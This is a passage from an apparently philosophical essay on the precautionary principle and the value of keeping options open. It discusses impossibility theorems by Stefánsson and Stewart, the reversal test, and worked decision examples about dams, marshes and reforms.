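*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) proves a stronger version that doesn't need dominance or exact compensation. The conflict arises because small, acceptable increases in risk can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose a difference in risk of at least one percentage point is large enough to matter. A company's safest factory design has a 1% chance of a catastrophic leak. A second design has a 1.4% chance, but is so much more productive that it is at least as good overall. A third has a 1.8% chance and a fourth 2.2%, each with enough extra benefit to be at least as good as the one before. If the ranking is consistent, the fourth design is at least as good as the first. But their risks differ by 1.2 points, so precaution requires the company to prefer the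 first.

A defender could use a fixed limit on risk instead of comparing differences. This allows a consistent ranking, but Stefánsson shows that it causes trouble when people divide a decision into parts. Suppose the limit is 1% and each of four farm chemicals adds a separate 0.3% risk of the same catastrophe. A regulator who considers them one at a time approves all four, for a total risk of about 1.2%. To avoid this, the regulator would have to consider together every chemical anyone might ever want to use. Keeping a running total would prevent the excess, but three nearly useless chemicals could then leave too little room under the limit for a valuable one.

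Boyer-Kassem would give up the trade-off condition, because he thinks people who accept the precautionary principle already regard catastrophes as a different kind of outcome that ordinary benefits can't offset. He also objects that Peterson's precaution condition depends only on the probability of the most likely catastrophe for each act. Suppose one way of repairing a leaking nuclear plant could kill the crew through five different accidents, each with a 4% chance, while another could kill them through a single accident with a 10% chance. The precaution condition favours the first repair, though it is about twice as likely to kill them. Stefánsson replies that the five accidents have the same outcome and should count as one, and that the theorem needs only cases with a single possible catastrophe.

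Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the conflict arises even when some values or probabilities can't be compared. He asks only which options are acceptable, so two options can both be acceptable even if neither is better and they aren't equally good. His precaution condition applies when each of two acts has one possible catastrophe and neither catastrophe is more acceptable than the other. It rules out an act that is sufficiently more likely than the alternative to cause its catastrophe. His trade-off condition requires only that the riskier act be acceptable in at least one pair of acts with the same possible outcomes. The two conditions contradict each other because the first rules out the act that the second allows.

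The proof is simple and shows that anyone who keeps the precaution condition must refuse every sufficiently large increase in risk, even if accepting it would end world poverty. Stefánsson finds this too implausible to take seriously, and notes that many defenders of precaution would agree.

Stewart's other theorem is less of a threat. It uses a rule that treats two acts as equally acceptable whenever the total chance of catastrophe is the same. Suppose one plan has a 4% chance of killing a thousand people and a 1% chance of killing a million, and another reverses those chances. The rule allows both, but we should clearly choose the first. A defender can drop that part of the rule and take the size of the catastrophe into account.

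For the harder conflict, Stewart suggests weighing trade-offs first and using precaution afterwards. People would keep only the options that are best under at least one reasonable set of probabilities, then choose the one with the highest expected value under the probabilities least favourable to it. Other philosophers reverse the order, avoiding catastrophe first and then maximising expected value.

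Weighing trade-offs first can discard the safest option. Suppose a town can build a reservoir, worth 20 if the climate becomes dry and 0 if it becomes wet, or raise its dykes, worth 0 if dry and 20 if wet. A mixture of the two is worth 9 either way. If the chance of a dry climate is between 30% and 70%, the expected value of the reservoir or the dykes could be as low as 6, but for any chance in that range, at least one of them has an expected value of 10 or more. The mixture is therefore never best, so Stewart's rule discards it, even though its lowest expected value is 9, compared with 6 for either alternative.

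A defender of caution probably does best to stop treating the precaution condition as a rule that always applies, and instead use precaution to choose between options that are already reasonable. Peterson's theorem is then no longer an objection. It never applied to the argument for waiting to learn, which compares expected values and accepts trade-offs throughout.

### Who will hold the option

The value of keeping an option open depends on how people will use it. Some people who doubt that humanity's future will be good still want to prevent extinction, because later generations could choose to end civilisation but nobody could restart it. Critics reply that this option is least likely to work when people most need it. A civilisation that could recognise it was causing terrible suffering and agree to stop would probably have avoided most of that suffering already. In the worst futures,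 the rulers may be cruel or indifferent, or people may be too far apart to coordinate.

Suppose the future has a 70% chance of being worth 100 and a 30% chance of being worth −100, for an expected value of 40. If people in every bad future could stop at 0, the expected value would rise to 70, so the option to stop would be worth 30. If they could do so in only one bad future out of ten, the option would be worth 3. Raising the chance of a good future from 70% to 75% would add 10 to the original expected value.

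This objection doesn't make extinction the better choice, since the expected value is still positive in the example. Careful successors may also learn things that nobody knows today, and they will still have some harms to prevent. But the objection does mean that people who leave a decision to their successors should work to make those successors wise and free enough to decide well.

Sometimes people should remove an option altogether. A laboratory that keeps the last samples of a deadly virus can continue to study it, but someone could also release it. If the laboratory's directors expect less careful people to take over, destroying the samples may be the cautious choice, even though it is irreversible.

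The same reasoning can justify making a good change hard to undo. Eckerström Liedholm points out that reversibility matters more if later people will have better values, and less if their values will be worse. Suppose a reform has an 80% chance of doing good worth 10 and a 20% chance of doing harm worth 10. If it is permanent, it is worth 6. If successors can repeal it before it takes effect, and would do so with probability a if it is harmful and b if it is good, it is worth

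6 + 2a − 8b

Allowing repeal is therefore better only if successors are more than four times as likely to repeal a harmful reform as a good one. If the reform has only a 60% chance of being good, the threshold falls to one and a half times. Overconfident reformers will therefore be too eager to make their reforms permanent. Reformers who bind their successors also need a stronger justification than someone who binds only their own future self.

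A change can also last without being hard to reverse. Eckerström Liedholm, who studies ways to improve the lives of wild animals, compares two methods. Pigeons that eat a contraceptive called nicarbazin start breeding again within days after people stop supplying it. Genetic engineering, which he thinks nobody should use in the wild until it is safe, could produce changes that animals pass on to their young and that people could later remove with similar tools. A good change made this way would survive neglect, but successors who wanted to undo it still could.

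### Whether caution is just a preference for the status quo

People often prefer things as they are simply because they are used to them. In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed the reversal test to check for this. Someone who thinks it would be bad to change something in one direction, and also bad to change it in the other, should explain why the present level is about the best. If they can't, there is reason to suspect status quo bias.

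Suppose a council refuses either to lower or to raise the water in its marsh by half a metre. It might have a good reason, such as that the birds have adapted to the present level or that any change would be expensive. If the council can't give such a reason, it may just be attached to the level it knows.

Bostrom and Ord also described a double reversal test, which allows for the cost and risk of change. Suppose rising groundwater is about to raise the marsh's water level by half a metre, and the council installs a drain to keep the level where it is. Years later, the groundwater falls again, so the marsh will end up half a metre lower unless the council removes the drain. If the council would happily leave the drain in place, it is accepting the lower level it refused before, and it has to explain why that level was worse when it was proposed.

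The argument from option value can pass these tests because it depends on which state is easier to leave, regardless of which one people are in now. If the marsh is already farmland, and the council can flood it for a few years and then cheaply drain it again, the argument favours trying the flood. Someone who appeals to flexibility to protect the marsh, but objects to this trial without a further reason, probably cares more about the status quo than about keeping options open.

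### When to act irreversibly now

Suppose the village below the natural dam has grown, so that a flood would now do harm of 100. There is a 60% chance that the dam is sound, in which case keeping the lake is worth 20. Leaving the lake alone for good is worth 0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100 = −28, and draining it permanently is worth 0. A survey would show within a year whether the dam is sound. If an unsound dam has a probability u of bursting before the survey is finished, waiting is worth

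0.6 × 20 − 0.4 × 100u = 12 − 40u

If u is above 0.3 and the villagers have no better way to gain time, they should drain the lake now. If they could pump out some of the water, at a cost of 2, and make the lake safe for a year, they could do the survey and expect 10. An irreversible act is rarely the best response to an emergency when a temporary one would also work.

For waiting to make sense, the survey must also be able to change what happens. If the only company able to drain the lake is about to leave, or if next year's council would ignore a bad report, waiting means leaving the lake alone for good. The villagers should then drain it now, even if the dam is unlikely to burst this year.

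They should still have a second engineer check the estimates if there is time. If draining the lake would wipe out a rare fish, they also have to weigh that loss against the danger of waiting. They can reduce the loss by moving some of the fish to another lake before they start.
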